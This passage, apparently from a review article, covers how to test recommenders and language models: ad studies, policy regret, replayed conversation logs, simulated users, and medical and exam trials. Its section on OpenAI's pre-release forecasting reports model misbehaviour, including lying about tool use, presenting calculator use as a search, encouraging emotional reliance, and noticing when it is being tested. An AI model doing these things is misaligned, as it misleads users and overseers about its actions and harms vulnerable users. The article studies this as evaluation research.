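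About 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora, 42% from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people not using it at all in the final month. A replay of listening sessions could not show most of this loss, because each recorded session begins with someone who has decided to listen.

However, a growing effect does not prove that people's responses are changing. If extra ads made an additional 0.1% of listeners quit each month, the gap would reach about 2% after 20 months, even if an ad was no more likely to drive someone away at the end than at the beginning. The effect leveled off, which is evidence against this simple explanation. But unlike Google, Pandora did not give all the groups the same ads at the end, so its experiment cannot separate learned habits from the continuing effect of the ads.

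### Hiding and replacing ads on Facebook

A more recent experiment seems to suggest that people care little about ads and hardly adapt to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 US Facebook users who agreed to install a browser extension for *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, a University of Warwick working paper. After six weeks of observation, the extension began hiding most ads for one group and replacing another group's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people. Each group had its own control group.

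Hiding ads cut their share of what people saw by 82%, but time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or 0.65 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The effect was about the same over 19 weeks, at 0.57 minutes a day. An analysis less sensitive to a few very heavy users gave a larger effect, equivalent to a rise of about 13%, which is still small compared with the cut in ads.

This result provides little evidence about ads blindness, because people cannot click on hidden ads. To test whether a break from ads made them more willing to click, the researchers would have had to bring the ads back and compare the two groups. Time on the platform and clicks on ads can also change differently. On LinkedIn, people's clicking on ads changed over the months, but there was no measurable long-term effect on the total number of interactions with the feed.

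The effect may be small because of earlier learning, since someone who has spent years learning to skip Facebook's ads gains little when they disappear. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, so participants who used Facebook on their phones still saw ads there.

The experiment was also too small to rule out gradual learning like that seen at Pandora. If Facebook users responded as Pandora's listeners did, an 82% cut in ads would raise usage by 1.6% at first and 5.7% later, a difference of about 0.4 minutes a day. With about 410 people in each of its two groups, the experiment could not reliably distinguish even 0.65 minutes a day from zero.

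A group of Facebook users who have seen no ads since 2013 provides stronger evidence that users adapt little to the number of ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied members of this group after nine years. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't, so those without ads spent about 10% more. That is not far from the 6% increase that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found after hiding most ads for six weeks. The two experiments differ in countries, devices and dates, but they give no sign of a large effect that takes years to appear.

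Over the first six weeks, the replaced ads made no significant difference to how much people used Facebook. Over the full 19 weeks, people who saw them spent 13% less time on Facebook than the control group, or 1.7 minutes less a day. That average includes the first six weeks, so the later decline was probably larger.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people gradually revised their opinion of Facebook as they kept seeing irrelevant ads. They did not measure those opinions, but the explanation fits Google's finding that people learn from the quality of ads. Whatever the reason, a six-week live test of the replaced ads would not have detected the drop in usage.

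### Clicking to influence an algorithm

People can also change their behavior without months of experience if they believe an algorithm is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed the behavior of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually.

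The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Everyone then listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, and another third that it would rely more on how long they listened to each song. The rest received no such information.

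The player actually chose everyone's songs at random, so any systematic difference in behavior had to come from what people had been told.

Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more to learn from.

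Some of the first difference may be obedience, since telling people that likes matter is almost a request to use them. But the instructions about listening time did not mention likes, and people who received them gave about three fewer likes than people who received no information. Obedience also does not easily explain the effect of promising recommendations. However, the two halves believed they were in different kinds of study, which may have affected how much effort they made.

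It is unclear how large these effects would be on a real platform. Platforms seldom explain their algorithms so directly, and people have to work out from experience what their clicks do. They may also behave differently when choosing news or looking for work than when trying out songs for ten minutes.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described trying to influence algorithms in everyday life. That figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely. One participant had given a "like" to a song they hated because they loved the band and hoped to hear similar ones.

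Users who change their habits in response to recommendations would undermine the theorem behind Yahoo's replay method, which assumes that each visitor would respond to a given story in the same way whichever agent chose it. How much this matters in practice depends on how people change their clicks. A log may still rank two recommenders correctly if people click more on everything, but it may not if they click "like" on songs they don't enjoy. Cen and colleagues' main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so we can't tell from it how often people clicked "like" on songs they didn't enjoy.

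A live test can mislead for the same reason. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender might get more likes because people are dissatisfied with it and want to steer it toward better recommendations.

### Regret and policy regret

Researchers usually judge learning algorithms by *regret*, which is how much worse an algorithm did than it would have done by always taking the best single action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that the standard definition makes little sense when people respond to the agent's earlier actions.

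Suppose an agent takes actions X₁, X₂ and so on over *T* rounds. In round *t* it suffers a loss *f_t* between 0 and 1, which can depend on everything it has done so far. The standard definition is

regret = max over *y* of E[ Σ ( *f_t*(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, X_t) − *f_t*(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, *y*) ) ],

where E is the average over the agent's random choices and *y* is a fixed alternative action. The second term changes what the agent does in round *t* but leaves its history as it was. It describes an agent that somehow takes action *y* every time while people go on responding to what the real agent did. A replay makes the same mistake.

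Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* instead:

policy regret = E[ Σ *f_t*(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over *y* of Σ *f_t*(*y*, …, *y*).

Here the alternative agent has taken action *y* from the start, and people respond to that history.

For example, a website can show either few ads or many on each visit. A visitor's interest in ads depends on what she saw last time. These are the clicks per 100 visits:

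| Ads on the last visit | Few ads now | Many ads now |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 5 | 7 |
| Many | 1 | 3 |

Whatever happened on the last visit, showing many ads now brings in two more clicks per 100 visits than showing few. But a site that always shows many ads gets 3 clicks per 100 visits, while one that always shows few gets 5.

The loss is 1 when a visitor doesn't click and 0 when she does. Over 1,000 visits, an agent that always shows many ads has a regret of zero, because its visitors are used to many ads and switching to few would only have lost clicks. Its policy regret is about 20, the number of clicks it gave up by making visitors lose interest. Arora and colleagues note that an agent can achieve low regret in this way, by making the alternatives look bad.

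### Testing for longer than people remember

Ideally, a learning agent's policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average disadvantage per round shrinks toward zero. Arora and colleagues proved that no agent can guarantee this if people's memory is unlimited.

The proof uses a first action whose effect is irreversible. One visitor never clicks again if her first page has many ads, and another never clicks again if it has few. Otherwise, each clicks on every visit. On the first visit, any agent must choose one of the two actions with probability at least 1/2. With the visitor who stops clicking after that action, it loses at least (*T* − 1)/2 clicks on average over *T* visits, whatever it does afterwards. Its ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first visit affects whether she clicks.

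Unlike this agent, a tester can try the two actions on different people, so a test with fixed groups can measure even an irreversible effect, as long as the groups don't influence each other. They could do so if, for instance, people in one group told the others that a driving program always gives way.

If people remember only the last *m* actions, a learning agent can also succeed. Arora and colleagues' method is to hold each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than *m*, and give the learning algorithm only the average loss for the block. If the original algorithm's regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), then

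policy regret ≤ τ × *R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ.

The first term is there because the algorithm now learns only once per block. The second accounts for the rounds at the start of each block, when people still remember the previous action. The third accounts for any rounds left over at the end.

For a standard algorithm whose regret grows with √*J*, the best block length grows with *T*^(1/3) and policy regret with *T*^(2/3). The average disadvantage per round shrinks toward zero, but the guarantee is weak when people remember many past actions. With two actions and a million rounds, the guarantee limits the disadvantage to about 0.04 per round if people remember one action. If they remember 30, the limit is about 0.66, which is almost useless when the largest possible loss is 1. Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could improve on these limits.

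The website example shows why the length of a block matters. If the site chooses at random on every visit, the previous visit is equally likely to have had few ads or many, whichever number the current visit has. Showing many ads then averages 5 clicks per 100 visits and showing few averages 3, so the worse policy appears better. If the site instead alternates between few and many ads in blocks of ten visits, showing few averages 4.6 clicks per 100 visits and showing many averages 3.4.

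Visitors remember only one visit, but the two policies still tie with blocks of four visits because the first visit in each block distorts the average. If the tester ignores that first visit, blocks of two are enough to show the true figures of 5 and 3. A test therefore has to last longer than people's memory of the previous agent, and the tester should leave out the early results when estimating the long-term effect.

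Nobody knows in advance how long people's memory is, so a tester can plot the effect over time and wait for it to level off, checking occasional users separately. But even a level curve can mislead, as the delayed response to the replaced Facebook ads shows.

Pandora tested its ads for over a year, but a company that updates its agent every few months cannot test each version that long. Like Google, it could run a few long tests and build a predictive model from them. It would need a new long test whenever it changed the agent in a way the earlier tests did not cover.

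## Recorded conversations continued by a new language model

OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, which left no time for a year-long test of each version. But companies that make language models have large logs of conversations. They can have a new model continue these conversations before any user uses it.

They can use a log in two ways:

- With a *fixed prefix*, the new model reads a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes only the next reply.
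- With *frozen user messages*, the new model answers the user's first message, then her second, and so on. Its replies take the place of the old model's, but her messages stay as they were.

A fixed prefix makes an open-loop test, while frozen user messages make a closed-loop test with a replayed person.

Suppose a user asked an old model what to cook for six guests, and it suggested lasagne. She asked whether she could make it the day before, and the model said yes. She then wrote that one guest doesn't eat beef and asked what to use instead. A new model that receives this conversation as a fixed prefix might reasonably suggest mushrooms.

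With frozen user messages, the new model might answer the first question by suggesting sea bass. The user asks whether she can make it the day before, and the model advises against it. She then asks what to use instead of the beef, but the dish the model suggested has no beef. A grader who expects a meat substitute would mark the model down even though it did nothing wrong. The model might also have begun by asking whether any guest had dietary restrictions. A real user would have mentioned the problem with beef, but the recorded reply doesn't answer the question, so this kind of test can penalize a model for asking.

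To avoid such drift, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) kept the earlier turns of each conversation fixed in *Audio MultiChallenge*. Their benchmark has 452 spoken conversations, and the model under test answers only the last message.

The new model then has to continue another model's conversation. One part of the benchmark tests whether a model stands by its earlier statements when a user challenges them. But those statements came from GPT-4o Audio or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models people talked to during recording. A new model that abandons them may simply disagree with the other model. The recording also stopped when the model failed, so the test may be harder for those two models than for models with other weaknesses.

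The quality of the borrowed replies also affects the score. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) took five long role-playing conversations and rewrote the character's replies to be better or worse, leaving the user's messages unchanged. Four models then continued each version. Better histories raised the models' average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, and worse ones lowered it by 0.13. Five conversations is a small sample, and a shift that affected every model equally would not change their ranking. But because the score depends partly on the borrowed replies, it does not measure how well a model would do in a conversation of its own.

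### Questions written for someone else's answers

Both designs are older than today's chatbots. According to *SimulatorArena* (2025), early tests gave a model a human-written conversation and scored a single reply, while later benchmarks used prewritten user messages.

In 2021, researchers checked such tests of question answering against live conversations. They used QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a passage she cannot see and another answers by quoting from it. The usual test gave a model each recorded question after a fixed prefix, which contained the earlier questions and the human's answers to them, regardless of what the model had answered.

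Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, had people talk to four models about 100 of the passages. Each person asked 8 to 12 questions, then saw the passage and judged the answers, and two others checked the judgments. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. The first three rows of the table show how closely the models' answers matched the recorded ones word for word, from 0 to 100. The last row shows the percentage of answers that people judged correct, so only the ranking of the models can be compared between that row and the others.

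| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded questions, human's earlier answers | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Recorded questions, model's own earlier answers | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| The same, with unclear questions rewritten | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| People asking their own questions | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow scored higher than BERT on the usual test, but people found BERT slightly better. ExCorD's lead over HAM also disappeared when people asked the questions. The gap between BERT and GraphFlow in the last row is small enough to be due to chance, but the conversations behind it differed meaningfully.

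BERT often replied that it could not answer, and 35% of the questions people asked it had no answer in the passage. For GraphFlow, which nearly always gave some answer, the figure was 21%. Li and colleagues explain that an answer, right or wrong, gives people something to follow up on. BERT was right on 95% of the unanswerable questions but only 76% of the others, so the extra unanswerable questions raised its score. If people had asked it unanswerable questions as often as they asked GraphFlow, it would have scored about 80%, just below GraphFlow's 81%.

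BERT's small lead therefore depended on how people reacted to it, which a fixed list of questions cannot reproduce. The lead was also somewhat undeserved, since BERT gained from questions that people may have asked because its earlier replies were unhelpful. A live test includes people's reactions, but a tester still has to decide whether the score measures anything useful.

The second row uses frozen user messages, with each model's own answers as the history. In 100 conversations with ExCorD, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid, for one of three reasons:

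- In 44% of these cases, a word no longer referred to anything. Asked for a band's first song, the model said it could not answer, and the next question was "How did it fare?"
- In 39%, the question did not fit the conversation. One asked whether the preacher Billy Graham retired after his mumps diagnosis, which the model had not mentioned.
- In 17%, the question still made sense but had a different correct answer. After the model described a different change in a band's lineup, "this change in crew" meant something else.

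In 37% of the cases where a reference was lost, the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question.

Li and colleagues proposed a way to fix the lost references. A program works out what each pronoun or phrase refers to, once with the human's answers as the history and once with the model's. If the results differ, it puts the original name into the question, so that "How did it fare?" becomes a question about a named song. The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid.

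Rewriting hardly changed the scores. The models ranked in the same order as in the human evaluation whether or not the frozen questions were rewritten. When Li and colleagues compared pairs of models passage by passage, every automatic test agreed with people less than 70% of the time. Making an old question clear cannot supply the question that a person would have asked next.

BERT ranked ahead of GraphFlow both on the frozen questions and in conversations with people, but apparently for different reasons. Both models faced the same share of unanswerable frozen questions. GraphFlow recognized only 33% of them when its own answers formed the history, compared with 59% when the human's answers did. It still beat BERT on the questions that had an answer.

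### Forecasting misbehavior before release

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that uses fixed prefixes to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
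2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the model was already in use. They applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

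The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one version to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the usual test predicted seven (54%).

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. No version had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Failing to detect a change is a real weakness, but all three misses reflect the same one. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right on 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts on 16. The simulation is probably better, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

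OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared 60 forecast rates with the real ones and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The high correlation partly reflects how much more common some kinds of misbehavior are than others. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 207 of every 100,000 replies, but in only 2 did it mention in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Assuming that rates will stay the same as the previous model's also gets most of these differences right. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

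The simulation was closer than this no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but no better on average, contrary to what Williams and colleagues had predicted. It was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the changes a developer most needs to know about before release, and came closer in 8 of those 11 cases.

Another advantage of real prefixes is that models seldom recognize them as tests. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for the standard tests.

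### Old prefixes and an imperfect copy of ChatGPT

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

There were two possible sources of error. People might have written different things to GPT-5.4 than they had to GPT-5.2, whose conversations supplied the prefixes. Or the test environment might have differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own, then had it rewrite replies in those conversations in the test environment. This gives

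real rate / forecast = (test rate on new prefixes / test rate on old prefixes) × (real rate / test rate on new prefixes).

GPT-5.4 writes every reply, and the forecast is the test rate on old prefixes. Only the prefixes differ in the first fraction on the right, and only the environment differs in the second. For example, if the forecast was 6 per 100,000, the test rate on new prefixes was 9 and the real rate was 27, the old prefixes account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 3. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

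Differences between the test environment and ChatGPT caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if they had copied ChatGPT perfectly. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. Tools are also hard to reproduce, because a web search may return different pages a month later.

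The prefixes probably mattered less because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and most people would have used both for much the same tasks. A forecast also averages over a great many conversations. The cook in the earlier example might ask about sea bass instead of beef, but this hardly affects how likely the model is to lie about a search.

This is good evidence that human reactions had only a modest effect on these forecasts, since the new prefixes contain what people actually wrote to GPT-5.4. But it covers only one change of model, and the conversations came from the second and third weeks after release, when people had had little time to adapt. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's capabilities jumped suddenly.

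One of the poorer forecasts concerned *emotional reliance*, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself. The forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The old prefixes can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, so some of the threefold error must come from the environment. The rest could arise because this misbehavior develops over several messages, as the user and the model respond to each other, but it could also reflect a change in who was using ChatGPT or what they wanted to talk about.

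Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a single reply may not capture how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns. In their preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. They report this in one sentence without figures, so the result is hard to interpret. Reactions over several turns may matter little for the average rates of these 20 kinds of misbehavior, or they may matter, but the simulated turns were not realistic enough to improve the forecasts.

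The environment is harder to simulate for agents that write code, because files and servers respond to what the agent does. The researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had it, so the judging model could no longer tell them apart.

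### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's logs, so the company also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. New models rewrote the last reply in about 100,000 of them. Williams and colleagues found that the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT logs. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

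Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts based on WildChat and the real rates of misbehavior, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for misbehavior that involves tools or long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

Conversations with much weaker models work better than one might expect. One likely reason is that most of them are short: about 67% contain no more than two user messages. A short prefix contains little or no reaction to the old model, so it doesn't matter much which model that was. The result is encouraging for simple requests but provides little evidence about long conversations.

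### Similar averages, different verdicts

A tester can see how strongly longer conversations depend on the model that took part in them by moving the user's messages from one model's conversation to another's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TurnFlow* with a benchmark that tests whether models keep track of what a user needs.

In one scenario, the owner of a bakery with two part-time employees plans a partnership with a coffee shop. Over several messages she adds daily deliveries at 6 a.m., a staffed counter, an online store and subscription boxes, then asks for a rollout plan. A model passes if its last reply points out that the bakery cannot manage all this.

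A simulated user plays the owner. After each reply, a language model records what the tested model asked, missed or got wrong. Fixed rules then determine how the user responds, for instance by correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and the language model writes the user's message.

Chen and colleagues compared this reactive user with three simpler methods on the same 200 combinations of scenario and model:

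| How the model was tested | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed prefix, last reply only | 32.5% |
| Frozen user messages | 35.0% |
| Simulated user who reacts | 36.5% |
| Facts presented in fixed wording | 43.5% |

The fixed wording made the task easier because it stated every fact plainly. The frozen messages came from earlier conversations with either the same model or a different one. They gave almost the same result as the reactive user, with a difference of three passes in 200.

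To test whether it matters which model the recorded user was talking to, the researchers looked for scenarios in which one model had passed with the reactive user and another had failed. They then gave one of the two models, the target, the user messages from the other model's conversation. In a second version, the target also received the other model's earlier replies and wrote only the last reply.

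| What the target received | Earlier failures that became passes | Earlier passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% |

When a model instead received user messages from one of its own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. When it received one of its own conversations in full, no verdicts changed.

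These changes go in both directions, so they can cancel out in an average, as errors in replayed traffic can. A benchmark that used one model's frozen messages to test every model could therefore give a reasonable average and still misjudge particular models in particular scenarios.

One likely cause is that the frozen messages contain reactions to the other model. Suppose the other model asked the bakery's owner how many people she employs, and she answered. The target gets her answer without having asked, so it may pass a test it should have failed. If the other model asked nothing, the target may ask good questions, get no answers, and fail a test it should have passed.

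The researchers chose pairs of models that had disagreed, which probably favors scenarios where small differences matter. The figures of 46% and 54% therefore don't show how often frozen messages would change verdicts in general. Judging from the percentages, there also seem to have been only about 48 pairs in each direction, which would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Since a model can only pass or fail, any changed verdict in these pairs will match the other model's verdict. To show that one model's success carries over to another, the researchers would also need to swap messages between models that had agreed and count how often the verdict changed. Even so, a rate of around 50%, compared with 3.6% in the control, is strong evidence that the source of the messages matters.

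No real users took part in the comparison. Replacing the language model behind the simulated user changed pass rates by at most 4 percentage points, and three people who read 40 of the conversations found them natural. But the simulated user can react only within limits, because she has to reach the scenario's final request. In one conversation, Kimi-K2.5 repeatedly warned the user, a candle maker, about a deal with a chain of shops. A real person might have listened, but Kimi-K2.5 finally complained that she had responded to every concern by taking on more obligations. The experiment shows that verdicts depend on how the simulated user reacts, but not whether simulated users react as real people would.

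Frozen user messages are the right choice for studying only how a model responds to its own earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and kept the user's messages the same. The messages still made sense because each revealed another part of a task, such as a math problem. In the tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. About a quarter of the results changed, although the success rate rose by less than 6 percentage points. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Li, Li and colleagues note that their results exclude any change in what a real user would have written next.

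### What the next reply can tell a developer

A fixed prefix is suited to questions about the reply itself. It gives

P(new model's reply | conversation so far),

averaged over conversations that people had with the old model. A developer can use it to estimate whether a new model will more often invent facts, help with a crime or claim to have finished a task that it hasn't. The main requirements are that conversations with the new model will be similar, and that the misbehavior is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages.

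The test leaves out how people would have arrived at that point with the new model and what they would do after its reply. An experiment with real people shows how much this can matter. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator in at least ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 and split the improvement into two parts:

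total gain = (new model, old prompts − old model, old prompts) + (new model, new prompts − new model, old prompts).

Each term is the average similarity between the generated images and the target picture. The first part, which a replay would measure, made up 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts once they saw what DALL-E 3 could do.

The old prompts never became incoherent, because the image generators treated each prompt separately, but the replay still missed about half of the improvement. The participants had a bonus to aim for and could see at once how close they were, so people may adjust less in ordinary conversations. But the participants adjusted within a single session of about 22 minutes.

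A fixed prefix is even less useful for finding out whether people will come to argue with a new model, trust it or depend on it. Suppose the new model disagrees with users more often than the old one did. Some users will argue back, but the log contains few such arguments because the old model gave people less reason to start one. The test therefore contains few cases that could show whether the new model keeps or abandons its position when users argue.

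Trust affects how much harm a bad reply does. If a model invents a source, a user who checks it loses a minute, but one who has learned to rely on the model may repeat the error at work. The reply gets the same grade in both cases. OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance records whether a model encourages dependence, but not whether anyone becomes dependent. Measuring that would require following the same people for months.

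Fixed prefixes could still help detect such changes after release. A developer could take prefixes from the same users' first week and sixth month with a model, and have an unchanged copy of the model write the next reply in each. Any systematic difference between the replies would come from changes in the conversations, including how people had learned to write to the model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. They could not tell how much of this variation came from users, because OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions in that time.

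## Real users compared with simulated users

A simulated user, unlike a recorded one, can answer whatever a new model writes. It also costs much less than a live test and puts nobody at risk. Researchers have to give simulated users and real people the same tasks to find out whether they answer alike, and several groups have done so.

### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

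The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of these scenarios. They assigned each person at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play the patient in another 300 conversations.

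| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Control group | about 45% | about 43% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

The 45% figure is approximate because it is derived from odds: the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. People using a model were worse at identifying the problem than people using their usual methods, and no better at choosing what to do.

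Information was lost at two points. When people described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. People then left about half of these correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were right, so people chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

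The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who said the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

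The scoring may explain part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and people named only 1.3 conditions on average. But this can't explain the gap in choosing the level of care, where GPT-4o alone was right 64.7% of the time and people using it were right at most 44.2% of the time.

The simulated patients were too successful and too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. They also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios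 per model, but a developer who relied on the simulated patients would have missed most of the problem.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results appeared. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the closest newer trial. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users described their real symptoms to one of five agents built on Google's Gemini models. One agent let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked further questions before listing possible diagnoses.

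For participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the agent's top five diagnoses. The agents that asked questions were on average 28% more accurate than the one that didn't, and their lists included the clinician's diagnosis in roughly three-quarters of cases. This suggests that better interviewing can recover much of the information that people leave out at first.

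The trial doesn't show whether people make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list rather than the participant's own conclusion and had no comparison group without AI. The agent that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already old by the time the trial ended.

Users with medical training can benefit a great deal from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than most patients which details to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

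Two other recent studies had no human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on written cases and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way such tests present a case affects how many failures they find. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison in Bean and colleagues' trial with current models, so it is unknown whether the gap has changed.

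### Exam questions turned into conversations

A model's own accuracy also differs from its users' accuracy outside medicine. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. People answered with the help of either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and in most of the study they earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. The resulting dataset has 7,336 conversations.

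A model's accuracy differed from its users' by 21 percentage points on average when it could reply only with the letter of an answer, as in many standard tests. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words, but the correlation between the two accuracies across individual questions was still only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if working with a user had made no difference.

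The choice of model also mattered less when people were involved. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone. Its lead was 9 points when people could consult the model straight away and 5 points when they first had to try the question themselves.

Users both caused errors and corrected them. When users gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations. In the rest, it often failed to do so because the user had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. Llama made more mistakes for users to catch. Users working with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions, compared with only 15% for GPT-4o.

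The researchers then tested whether a simulated user could predict these results. They first instructed GPT-4o to play the user, then trained it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. These are the correlations with real users' accuracy:

| Method of prediction | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
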